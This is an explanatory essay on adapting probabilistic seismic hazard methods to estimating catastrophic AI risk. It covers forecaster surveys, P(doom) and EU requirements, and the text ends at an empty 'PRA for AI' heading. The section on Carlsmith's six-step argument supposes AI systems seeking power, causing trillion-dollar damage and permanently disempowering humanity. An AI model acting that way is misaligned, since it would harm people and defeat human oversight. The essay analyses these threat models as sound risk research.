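# Applying seismic hazard methods to estimates of catastrophic AI risk

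## What is seismic hazard analysis, and why consider it for AI?

Seismic hazard analysis is the part of earthquake engineering that estimates how hard the ground at a given place may shake, and how often. Governments and companies use it to write building codes, set earthquake insurance rates and choose safety criteria for nuclear power plants. The standard method, probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), estimates the annual rate at which shaking at a site will exceed each level of severity, summed over all the earthquakes that the analysts think possible. The results are plotted as a hazard curve, which falls as severity increases because violent shaking is rarer than weak shaking.

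The shaking that matters most for safety is too rare for seismologists to estimate its frequency by counting past events. Baker (2015) notes in *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that, with thousands of years of observations at a site, they could plot how often shaking exceeds each level directly from the data, as people often do for floods. Since nobody can wait that long before building, seismologists calculate this curve from models of where earthquakes start, how large they get and how strongly each would shake the site.

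People who have to make decisions about AI catastrophes face the same problem in a worse form. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit all call on developers to assess large-scale risks, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find that these texts leave the method largely undefined. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no agreement on what that is. There is also no record of AI catastrophes to work from. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) treats AI subscriptions as an actuary would treat insurance policies. It considers modest catastrophes, such as a drop in model quality that raises costs for every customer at once, and even for these it finds too little loss data to fit the extreme end of the distribution, so it uses analogues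 such as cloud outages. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), a deeper problem is that many of the risks are unanticipated as well as unobserved, so analysts cannot yet list the events whose probabilities they would estimate.

AI risk researchers have begun to borrow methods from older fields. Jackson and colleagues trace current AI risk models to five research traditions. One is probabilistic safety analysis, which the nuclear industry first applied on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Earthquake engineering is not among the five, although earthquake engineers have spent more than half a century estimating the rates of events that nobody has seen at the site they are studying.

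### Cornell's case against the "maximum credible" earthquake

The method goes back to C. Allin Cornell, an American civil engineer. *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis* (Cornell, 1968) starts with an engineer's choice between paying for a stronger structure and accepting a higher risk of loss. To choose well, the engineer needs to know about both the shaking that brings buildings down and moderate shaking, which may crack walls or temporarily shut down a power plant.

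Seismologists at the time often supplied one number, the "probable maximum" or "maximum credible" intensity of shaking. Cornell thought these numbers were ill defined. Even a well-defined number, such as the intensity expected once in 50 years, would not have satisfied him, because it does not show how quickly the risk falls as the design gets stronger. The engineer needed to know the return period for every level of shaking, which is the average time between shaking of at least that strength.

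Cornell illustrates the relation with a site in Turkey, 40 km from a major fault system. Cornell measures shaking on the Modified Mercalli scale, which has twelve steps based on effects on people and buildings. The formula gives an intensity of about 6.4 for a return period of 100 years and about 8.7 for 1,000 years. Raising the design intensity by 0.7 halves the yearly chance that an earthquake will exceed it. An engineer can compare that reduction with the cost of the extra steel, but could not do so with only a "maximum credible" figure.

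Cornell also wanted to separate the seismologist's job from the engineer's. He suspected that seismologists gave more cautious estimates for more important projects, and so made part of the safety decision themselves without knowing what safety cost. Under his method, they would give their best estimates of how active each earthquake source was, and the engineer would decide how much protection to buy. Every assumption would be explicit and open to revision. *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?* (Mulargia, Stark and Geller, 2017) is more critical of this separation. It describes PSHA as a "black box" that meets a need for seemingly objective due diligence and spares engineers the details of the earth science. Both descriptions can be true, and a similar method for AI would be open to both.

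Another problem with designing for the worst case is that nobody can identify it. Baker imagines a site with two nearby faults, one capable of a magnitude 6.5 earthquake 10 km away and the other of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake 20 km away. The smaller, nearer earthquake produces stronger rapid vibrations and the larger one stronger slow vibrations, so which is worse depends on the building. Where geologists have mapped no faults, the worst case becomes the largest conceivable earthquake directly beneath the site, however improbable. The same earthquake also shakes similar places very differently. In Taiwan's 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake, instruments between 1 and 3 km from the rupture recorded values of one standard measure of shaking from 0.15 g to more than 1 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Whatever worst case is chosen, someone can always propose a larger one. Engineers still use the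 abbreviation MCE, but it now stands for "maximum considered earthquake" instead of "maximum credible earthquake".

### The basic terms

In seismology, hazard is the shaking and risk is the loss it causes to what is exposed. Identical faults under an empty desert and a city present the same hazard, but the risk is much greater in the city. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) likewise defines a hazard as a process or condition that may cause harm, and treats risk as requiring that something of value be at stake. People in the field still confuse the two words. *Comment on "Comparison between probabilistic seismic hazard analysis and flood frequency analysis"* (2005) accuses the two researchers it answers of doing so consistently, and Cornell's title uses "risk" where a seismologist would now write "hazard".

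Exceedance means shaking harder than a stated level, and the annual rate of exceedance is the expected number of times this happens per year. *Earthquake Hazards 101*, a primer on reading hazard maps, uses the example of an imaginary town, Nowhere City. The map gives the town a ground acceleration between 4 and 8 percent of g, with a 5 percent chance of exceedance in 50 years. This means the ground has a one in twenty chance of accelerating harder than the mapped value at least once in those 50 years.

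The return period is the average time between exceedances, calculated as one divided by the annual rate of exceedance. In the standard example from Baker (2008), *An Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA)*, a rate of 0.01 a year means a return period of 100 years. Analysts nearly always assume that earthquakes arrive independently at a constant rate, λ, which makes the chance of at least one exceedance in t years 1 − e^(−λt). For the 100-year level, that chance is about 1 percent in any one year, including the year after an exceedance, and 63 percent over a century. By the same formula, Nowhere City's 5 percent chance in 50 years corresponds to a return period of about 975 years. This figure is calculated from a model, so it doesn't require 975 years of measurements. Because people often mistake return periods for schedules, Baker suggests reporting rates instead.

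Aleatory variability is scatter that a model treats as chance, such as the magnitude of the next earthquake on a fault. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the largest earthquake that the fault can produce. That question presumably has a right answer, and research might get closer to it.

A US National Research Council panel found in *Treatment of Uncertainty* that the split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. Suppose little is known about the faults in a region. If an analyst treats earthquakes there as striking at random, most of the uncertainty is aleatory. If the analyst instead models hidden faults whose number and positions are unknown, most of it is epistemic. The average hazard comes out about the same either way. The panel compared this to a coin toss. The uncertainty is aleatory before the toss and epistemic once the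 coin has landed under someone's hand, but a sensible person would bet the same way in both cases.

### A hazard curve is not a hazard rate

In work on AI, "hazard" often refers not to seismic hazard but to the hazard rate, a quantity from survival statistics, which studies how long people live or machines run before they fail. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a regulator might pace AI development, uses the term for the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already. At 0.01 a month, the hazard adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests capping each leading company's existential risk at 1 percent a month, which is a limit on a hazard rate.

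Gan's hazard rate describes one event, an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and changes over time as systems grow more capable and safety research advances. A seismic hazard curve shows the annual rate at which shaking exceeds each level of severity, and in its usual form these rates do not change over time. The formulas are similar because, if earthquakes arrive independently at a constant rate, the annual rate of exceeding any fixed level is itself a constant hazard rate. The curve is therefore a set of constant hazard rates, one for each level of shaking. Gan's single rate cannot be read as such a curve because it does not distinguish a loss of control that kills a thousand people from one that kills everybody.

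### What counts as an AI catastrophe

Writers on AI do not agree on what a catastrophe is. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. It includes existential risk, which threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Loss of control in Gan's sense need not kill anyone on the day it happens. Anyone estimating rates has to define an AI catastrophe as harm caused by AI above some threshold of deaths or damage, and state the threshold each time. More than a million deaths and more than a billion deaths are different events, and the second cannot be more frequent than the first.

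The best-known number in the field, "P(doom)", does not meet this standard. It is a person's subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally includes human extinction, permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard way to calculate the figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects expert guesses that range from 0 to almost 100 percent. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but it is hard to say how much, because a percentage alone doesn't specify the severity threshold, the period it covers or the model of the world behind it.

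Published estimates of AI risk can differ widely because they are estimates of different events. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average estimate in March 2026 for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Gan, following the AI Futures Project, uses a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI during an 18-month burst of progress in which developers go at full speed. Someone could accept both numbers if they expected the burst not to happen, or expected most people to survive a loss of control.

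The period an estimate covers can, by itself, greatly change its meaning. A hypothetical estimate of 10 percent implies a rate of about 0.14 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly over 74 years, but about 2.6 percent a year over four years. The second rate is more than eighteen times as high and would justify quite different precautions. The model behind the estimate is harder to recover than the period, since it is often just what the person has read and thought about. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were also the least worried.

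### The tools and the disputes that test them

Seismology has a tool to address each of these omissions. A hazard curve would give a rate for every severity threshold instead of one probability for "doom". Annual rates, or the return periods derived from them, would make estimates for different time horizons comparable. The differing models could go into a logic tree, which is a branching set of alternative models and parameter values, each with a weight. Each path through the tree yields one hazard curve, so people who disagree about how the world works can at least see how much each disagreement changes the answer.

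Seismologists dispute how well these methods work for earthquakes. Japan's national hazard map had seriously understated the danger in the area struck by the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, and seismologists have argued about what such failures imply for probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA). They also disagree about whether the frequency of small earthquakes can be used to estimate how often the largest ones occur. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. The rival characteristic earthquake hypothesis holds that a fault segment repeatedly produces a typical large earthquake, and does so more often than its small earthquakes would suggest. Mulargia and colleagues reject this hypothesis and say that no existing method, including PSHA, gives reliable estimates of seismic hazard. They quote another seismologist, Roger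 Musson, who regards PSHA as successful in "countless studies worldwide".

AI also differs from earthquakes in three ways. First, AI has no long record of disasters of any size, whereas Cornell's Turkish example drew on a record 1,953 years long. *Why They Disagree* (2025) includes the argument, which some critics consider decisive, that a valid probability requires prior occurrences and known mechanisms. PSHA does estimate shaking that nobody has recorded at a site, but it draws on many smaller earthquakes and a partly understood mechanism. Second, seismologists can pool many sites, which isn't possible for a global AI catastrophe because it has only one. Among a thousand towns, about one a year should experience shaking above its own 1,000-year level, so seismologists may be able to detect a badly wrong map within decades, though less clearly than this suggests because neighbouring towns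 shake together. Third, people create the hazard from AI. They choose what to build and how fast, and they can change course after seeing an estimate, which could make the estimate wrong even if it was reasonable at the time.

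## How is a seismic hazard curve calculated?

To calculate a seismic hazard curve, analysts choose a level of shaking and estimate, for every earthquake that could affect a site, how often it happens and how likely it is to shake the site harder than that level. They multiply these two numbers for each earthquake and add up the products to get the annual rate of exceedance for that level. Repeating the calculation for other levels gives the curve. Beauval (2025), in *Earth science data for estimation of probabilistic seismic hazard and risk*, introduces the method with two earthquakes that threaten Quito, the capital of Ecuador. One has a magnitude of 8.2 and happens about once every 800 years where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. The other has a magnitude of 6.0 and happens about once every 600 years on the Quito fault. A full calculation includes every magnitude and location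 that analysts think possible.

### Sources, rates and magnitudes

Analysts first map the earthquake sources. A source is either a fault that geologists have identified or, where they haven't identified one, an area within which earthquakes may start anywhere. Beauval's team modelled Ecuador's shallow earthquakes once with areas whose activity matches the record of past earthquakes, and once with a simplified set of faults whose activity depends on how fast they slip.

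The record of past earthquakes gets worse the further back it goes. Instruments have measured earthquakes well since about 1960, but before 1900 seismologists depend mostly on written accounts of damage, which in Ecuador start around 1500. Some written accounts are hard to interpret. Several researchers have interpreted ancient texts as describing a single earthquake of magnitude 7.3 to 8.0 in the eastern Mediterranean in 746. Others think there were at least two earthquakes of about magnitude 7, eleven years and hundreds of kilometres apart, which later readers mistook for one because the texts use different dating systems.

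Each source then needs a rate of earthquakes and a distribution of magnitudes. The usual starting point is the Gutenberg–Richter law:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude M or greater. The constant a sets the overall level of activity, and b sets how quickly the numbers fall as magnitude rises. Usually b is close to 1, which produces the tenfold drop with each unit of magnitude. In a hypothetical region with a = 4 and b = 1, earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more happen on average once every 10 years, magnitude 6 or more once every 100 years, and magnitude 7 or more once every 1,000 years. Analysts who prefer the characteristic earthquake model for a particular fault use it in place of this distribution and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged.

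The Gutenberg-Richter law cannot hold for ever-larger earthquakes. Each step of one magnitude multiplies an earthquake's seismic moment, a physical measure of its size, by about 32. If earthquakes become only ten times rarer with each step, each band of magnitudes releases about three times as much total moment as the band below it, and the sum over all bands is infinite. For this reason, Corral and Serra (2019), in *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution*, conclude that the law must fail at some large magnitude. Faults also have a limited area, which limits magnitude because an earthquake's magnitude depends on how much of that area breaks.

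Analysts can either cut off the distribution at a maximum magnitude or taper it gradually. Baker cuts it off. With b = 1 and magnitudes limited to between 5 and 8, about 90 percent of earthquakes are below magnitude 6 and fewer than 1 percent are above 7. In the tapered version, the number of earthquakes begins to fall faster than the law predicts near a "corner magnitude".

The stop or the corner is hard to locate from data. Using a global catalogue of 7,585 earthquakes from 1977 to 2012, Corral and Serra could place the corner only somewhere between magnitude 8.6 and 10.2. They expect a much narrower range by the end of this century, whereas an earlier study, whose statistics they reject, implied that this could take up to 200,000 years. A single fault provides far fewer earthquakes. *Characterization of the tail of the distribution of earthquake magnitudes* (2008) adds that many large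 earthquakes break several faults or segments together, in combinations that are difficult or impossible to determine in advance. *General theory of the modified Gutenberg-Richter law for large seismic moments* explains that when a record contains no great earthquake, the distribution may appear to stop at a magnitude well below its real limit.

When analysts estimate earthquake rates from fault slip, assuming a higher maximum magnitude can lower the estimated rate of moderate shaking, even though it sounds more cautious. Analysts multiply the fault's area by its slip rate and the stiffness of the rock to get the average moment that the fault must release per year, then divide this moment among earthquakes of different sizes. The largest earthquakes account for most of it, so a higher maximum leaves less for the smaller ones. Under Beauval's formula with b = 1, raising the maximum magnitude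 by one unit cuts the rate of all the smaller earthquakes to about a third.

### Predicting the shaking

The next step is to work out how far the earthquakes will be from the site. Analysts generally assume that an earthquake is equally likely to start anywhere on its source. In one of Baker's examples, the site is at the centre of a circular zone with a radius of 100 km, so only 1 percent of the earthquakes start within 10 km and 75 percent start more than 50 km away. The calculation still includes the worst case, an earthquake directly beneath the site, but with very little weight.

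A ground-motion model then predicts how strongly each earthquake would shake the site. It is a formula that researchers fit to recordings of past earthquakes. Modern versions have dozens of coefficients and take account of the local soil and the type of faulting. Baker uses a simple, obsolete one from 1979:

ln PGA = −0.152 + 0.859M − 1.803 ln(R + 25)

PGA is peak ground acceleration, measured in g, and R is the distance in kilometres. For a magnitude 6.5 earthquake 10 km away, the formula gives a median PGA of 0.38 g, so half of such earthquakes would shake the site harder. The logarithm of the actual shaking follows a bell curve around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.57, so one standard deviation multiplies or divides the shaking by about 1.8. The chance that a magnitude 6.5 earthquake shakes the site at more than 1 g is about 16 percent at 3 km, 4 percent at 10 km and 0.08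 percent at 30 km.

The scatter is large because magnitude and distance only crudely describe how a fault breaks and how waves travel through uneven rock. Baker doubted it could be reduced much in the near future. Some newer models reduce it by learning which places repeatedly shake more or less than average, instead of treating those differences as chance. *Scalable Gaussian Process for Learning Non-Ergodic Ground Motion Model from Physics-Based Simulations* (2026) describes one such model, which moves part of the scatter from aleatory variability to epistemic uncertainty. Its hazard curves were more accurate than a conventional model's when judged against computer simulations, not recorded earthquakes. Many countries lack the data for even a conventional model. Ecuador has about 80 instruments for recording strong shaking and no ground-motion model of its own, so Beauval's team borrowed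 models based on data from Chile, Japan and elsewhere.

### The hazard integral

The full calculation combines these pieces in one formula. Johnson and Pagani (2021), in their *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) Training Manual*, call it the hazard integral and credit it to Cornell's 1968 paper. In a slightly shortened form of Baker's notation, it is:

λ(IM > x) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∫∫ P(IM > x | m, r) fᵢ(m) gᵢ(r) dr dm

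- IM is the intensity measure, meaning the kind of shaking that matters for the project, such as peak ground acceleration. The level of interest is x.
- λ(IM > x) is the annual rate at which shaking at the site exceeds x.
- Σᵢ means "add up over all sources", where i is the number of the source.
- νᵢ is the number of earthquakes per year on source i above some minimum magnitude, often 5, below which analysts expect no serious damage.
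- P(IM > x | m, r) is the chance that an earthquake of magnitude m at distance r shakes the site harder than x. It comes from the ground-motion model.
- fᵢ(m) and gᵢ(r) are probability densities, which describe how likely each magnitude and each distance is for an earthquake on source i.
- The two integrals, with dr and dm, add up the results over all distances and over all magnitudes from the minimum to the maximum.

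Software replaces the integrals with sums over narrow bands of magnitude and distance. Multiplying fᵢ(m) by gᵢ(r) is correct only if magnitude and distance are independent. When they are not, analysts use a joint distribution of the two.

The documentation for OpenQuake, a program for these calculations, also lists the assumption that an earthquake does not change the chance of others, whether on the same source or a different one. Real earthquakes do set off others, and analysts usually remove aftershocks from the record before estimating rates. Expected numbers of earthquakes can be added even if the earthquakes are not independent, so the assumption matters more when analysts convert the total into a probability over, say, 50 years.

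### A worked example, and where the hazard comes from

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a site is near two earthquake sources. Source A often has earthquakes, but they mostly cause weak shaking at the site. Source B rarely has an earthquake, but it shakes the site hard when it does.

| | Earthquakes a year | Chance each exceeds 0.2 g | Annual rate above 0.2 g | Chance each exceeds 0.4 g | Annual rate above 0.4 g |
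|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.05 | 2% | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.00005 |
| Source B | 0.002 | 50% | 0.001 | 15% | 0.0003 |
| Total | 0.052 | | 0.002 | | 0.00035 |

The totals are two points on the site's hazard curve. The return period is 500 years for shaking above 0.2 g and about 2,900 years for shaking above 0.4 g.

A and B contribute equally at 0.2 g, but B supplies 86 percent of the total at 0.4 g (0.0003 out of 0.00035), even though A has 25 times as many earthquakes. Tracing a total back to its sources is called disaggregation, and it shows analysts which estimates matter most. If geologists found that B was twice as active as they had thought, the rate above 0.4 g would rise from 0.00035 to 0.00065. The same discovery about A would raise it only to 0.0004.

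Analysts can also disaggregate by magnitude. Baker does this for a single source 10 km from a site, with 0.02 earthquakes a year between magnitudes 5 and 8. Earthquakes of magnitude 5 to 5.25 are so common that they cause about 20 percent of the shaking above 0.2 g, but they cause almost none of the shaking above 1 g. About half of the shaking above 1 g comes from earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, which make up less than 1 percent of the total. An analyst who misjudged the rate of these large earthquakes could therefore get the rate of moderate shaking about right but be badly wrong about the rate of extreme shaking.

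*Disaggregation of Seismic Hazard* (Bazzurro and Cornell, 1999) describes the practice of breaking hazard down by magnitude, distance and epsilon, the number of standard deviations by which the shaking exceeds the ground-motion model's median. A high epsilon means the hazard comes from earthquakes that shake the site unusually hard for their size and distance.

### From hazard to risk

Engineers estimate risk by combining the hazard curve with a fragility curve, which gives the chance that a structure fails at each level of shaking. The fragility curve rises gradually because nobody knows exactly how much shaking a given building can take. Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues (2007), in *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States*, say this is uncertain because earthquakes with the same peak shaking can differ in other ways that affect a building, and because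 construction details vary. They assumed a 10 percent chance of collapse at the level of shaking on the national design map, based partly on computer simulations of buildings that met the US code.

Clemett et al. (2023), in *Evaluation of typology-specific fragility curves*, write the combination as:

λ_c = ∫ P(F | a) |dH(a)/da| da

Here λ_c is the annual rate of collapse and a is the level of shaking. The fragility curve, P(F | a), gives the chance of failure at that level. H(a) is the hazard curve and |dH(a)/da| is its steepness, so |dH(a)/da| da is the annual rate of shaking within a narrow band around a. The integral multiplies the rate of shaking in each band by the chance that shaking at that level makes the building collapse, then adds the results.

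The invented site above can illustrate this if its shaking is divided into two wide bands. Shaking between 0.2 g and 0.4 g happens at a rate of 0.002 − 0.00035 = 0.00165 a year, and stronger shaking at 0.00035 a year. Suppose a building has a 5 percent chance of collapse in the lower band, a 40 percent chance in the upper band and no chance below 0.2 g. Its collapse rate is then 0.00165 × 0.05 + 0.00035 × 0.4, or about 0.00022 a year. Now suppose a second site has the same rate above 0.2 g but a rate of only 0.0001 above 0.4 g. The same building would collapse there at a rate of about 0.00014 a year, almost 40 percent less often, although both sites have the same 500-year shaking of 0.2 g.

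For years, US design maps for most of the country showed the level of shaking that had a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, so buildings designed to them faced equal hazard but unequal risk of collapse. Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues calculated that equalising the risk would lower the design values by up to about 30 percent in places such as coastal Oregon and the area around Charleston, South Carolina. Since 2012 the International Building Code has aimed for a 1 percent chance of collapse in 50 years.

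Places near very active faults still have a higher risk, because the code caps the design shaking there at the level that analysts expect from one characteristic earthquake. This cap relies on the kind of single design earthquake that Cornell argued against in 1968. Luco, Liu and Rukstales (2017), in *A Risk-Targeted Alternative to Deterministic Capping of Maximum Considered Earthquake Ground Motion*, calculate that the chance of collapse in these areas is typically 2 to 3 percent in 50 years and as high as 9.5 percent in places. Between 11 and 12 million people live in these areas.

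### Extreme shaking at Yucca Mountain

The calculation can produce absurd results at very long return periods. The best-known case is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which the United States chose as the underground storage site for its most radioactive waste. Several dozen scientists, engineers and analysts completed a three-year hazard analysis of the site in 1998. *Bounding Peak Ground Velocities for Seismic Events at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (King, Coppersmith and Quittmeyer, 2004) explains that regulations required the project to consider shaking with an annual probability as low as one in 100 million. This corresponds to a return period of 100 million years, about ten times the age of the mountain.

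When analysts extended the 1998 curve that far, it gave a peak acceleration of 11 g and a peak ground velocity of 13 metres per second. Even at a rate of one in a million a year, it gave 3 g and 3 metres per second. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013), in *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain*, compare these values with more than 100,000 recordings from around the world. The highest acceleration in those recordings was 2.4 g and the highest velocity was 3.2 metres per second, although an instrument in Japan recorded an acceleration of about 4 g in 2008. They write that most qualified seismologists consider the upper values for Yucca Mountain physically impossible.

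The extreme values come from the scatter in the ground-motion models. A bell curve has no upper limit, so any level of shaking has some chance, however small, of being exceeded. With Baker's simple formula, one in ten magnitude 6.5 earthquakes at 10 km would exceed 0.78 g, and one in a million would exceed 5.6 g. The second figure also depends heavily on the width of the bell curve. Increasing the standard deviation from 0.57 to a hypothetical 0.70 raises the one-in-ten value only to 0.92 g, but it raises the one-in-a-million value to 10.5 g. An analyst could hardly distinguish the two curves using recordings of ordinary shaking. According to a USGS workshop report (2006), extreme values like these will appear in any PSHA at low enough probabilities if nothing limits the scatter.

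Analysts often remedy this by cutting off the bell curve at two or three standard deviations. Hanks and colleagues found no justification for this, since recorded velocities follow the curve up to at least three standard deviations. They accept only a cutoff that has a physical basis, such as the strength of rock. One member of the research programme, D.J. Andrews, simulated an earthquake that released nearly all the stress on the fault beside the mountain. The ground slipped by 15 metres at the surface, more than twice as far as in any known earthquake of that type in recent geological history. The horizontal velocity at the repository reached 4.3 metres per second if the rock stayed elastic and 3.6 if it could yield. More extreme assumptions about friction could raise the elastic figure by a third, still less than half of 13 metres per second.

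The landscape provides separate evidence. In 1968, Boxcar, an underground nuclear test on a nearby mesa, broke 5-metre-wide boulders off a cliff. The ground near such tests moves about as violently as the 1998 analysis predicted for its rarest earthquakes. Yucca Mountain has no comparable damage, and boulders have lain undisturbed on its slopes for hundreds of thousands of years. The rock inside the mountain also contains small, intact cavities that strong shaking would have cracked. Hanks and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that the rock has moved at even 1 to 2 metres per second since it formed about 12 million years ago.

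Precariously balanced rocks on the mountain's west face test the 1998 curve at shorter return periods, because much weaker shaking would topple them. Most have probably stood there for more than 50,000 years, which would be unlikely if the curve were right about shaking with return periods of 5,000 to 100,000 years. This evidence is less secure, because the rocks would be consistent with the curve if they had been precarious for only 15,000 years, the lowest estimate of their age.

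Hanks and colleagues conclude that the 1998 curve was too high even at return periods of 1,000 years. They attribute most of the error there to the older ground-motion models, which had higher median predictions than newer models based on more data. Unlimited scatter cannot be the main reason at that return period.

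## How are catastrophic AI risks estimated now?

Researchers estimate catastrophic AI risk mainly by surveying panels of forecasters, by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, and by adapting models engineers use for accidents and attacks. Their estimates range from the probability of human extinction by 2100 to the expected yearly loss from ransomware. Some of these estimates give one or two points on a hazard curve, but none gives the full curve.

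### Panels of forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting mostly political and economic events in the near future. From June to October, they revised their forecasts over four stages and worked in teams to write out their reasons. Participants who gave good reasons won prizes.

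Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. There is some evidence that people who do well at this also make better short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether they also make better long-range ones.

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median forecasts:

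| | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: AI experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| By 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| By 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups were still far apart after months of discussion. The experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction was about eight times as high. Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, had a median of 3 percent for a catastrophe by 2100. This could mean that better forecasters worry less, but the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests this may simply reflect how often members of that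 small community talk to one another.

Some of the disagreement was about whether very advanced AI would arrive at all. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1 percent, compared with 0.225 percent for the same people in the tournament, and the experts' median was 6 percent, compared with 2 percent. The gap between the groups narrowed only from a factor of nine to six. The comparison is rough because the later question, unlike the tournament's, counted extinction from any cause.

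The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a later survey, from May and June 2026, that used the same definition of a catastrophe but asked for forecasts under different rates of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. With slow progress, the median expert gave a 0.08 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1, 5 and 10 percent.

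The pace of progress therefore changes the estimate by a factor of five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Forecasters on both sides wrote that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Combining the two sets of figures into a single forecast would require the probability of each scenario and of anything in between. Even the rapid-progress figure for 2100 is below the 12 percent from 2022, but the 2022 figure came from a different panel with only 30 AI experts, so the difference is weak evidence that opinion has changed.

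### Carlsmith's six steps

A panel's median does not show how the forecasters think a catastrophe would happen. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith described one route in detail and estimated the probability of each step. The report concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy.

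Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The second column of figures comes from the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who reviewed the report.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 55% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% |
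| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 40% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% |
| All six | 5% | 3.5% |

Carlsmith's probabilities can be multiplied even though the steps depend on one another, because each probability takes the earlier steps as given. The first four steps give a probability of about 13.5 percent for damage of more than $1 trillion, and the first five give about 5.4 percent for a permanent loss of human power. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

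Open Philanthropy asked for reviews, and Carlsmith published those of twelve people. One reviewer, Tarsney, reached a total close to Carlsmith's, but for different reasons. Tarsney thought AI systems were less likely to seek power so destructively, and thought it plausible that humans should have handed over power in some of the cases where AI took it. Similar totals can therefore hide disagreement about most of the steps.

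Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, put the risk at more than 77 percent. He objected that the six-step argument makes catastrophe seem to require many things to go wrong, when he thought survival required many things to go right. People who split an event into many stages may also tend to underestimate the probability of each one. Six steps at 80 percent each multiply to 26 percent, but six at 90 percent multiply to 53 percent, so a modest error repeated at every step can halve the answer. The chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, as Carlsmith acknowledges. In a seismic calculation, analysts would treat the chain as a single source and add the contributions of all the others.

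In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad, another of the reviewers, later challenged the reasoning behind the middle steps. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same useful means, such as power. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes a version that strong. Anyone who accepts his argument can lower the probabilities of the relevant steps and recalculate the total, which halves if, for example, the fourth probability is halved.

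### What the EU asks for

AI companies mostly assess catastrophic risk by testing what their models can do. If a model exceeds a set level of dangerous capability, the company adds safeguards. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that such tests measure a source of risk and not the risk itself. The amount of harm also depends on who misuses the model, whom they target and how well the target defends itself. Without estimating the risk, a company can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it.

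The EU's Code of Practice covers the most advanced general-purpose models, which the EU AI Act regards as posing systemic risk. In addition to testing capabilities, companies that sign the Code agree to model (under Measure 3.3) and estimate the risks of cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Jackson and colleagues found that the Code doesn't define methods for doing this, so two companies could follow it in good faith and produce results that nobody can compare.

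### PRA for AI

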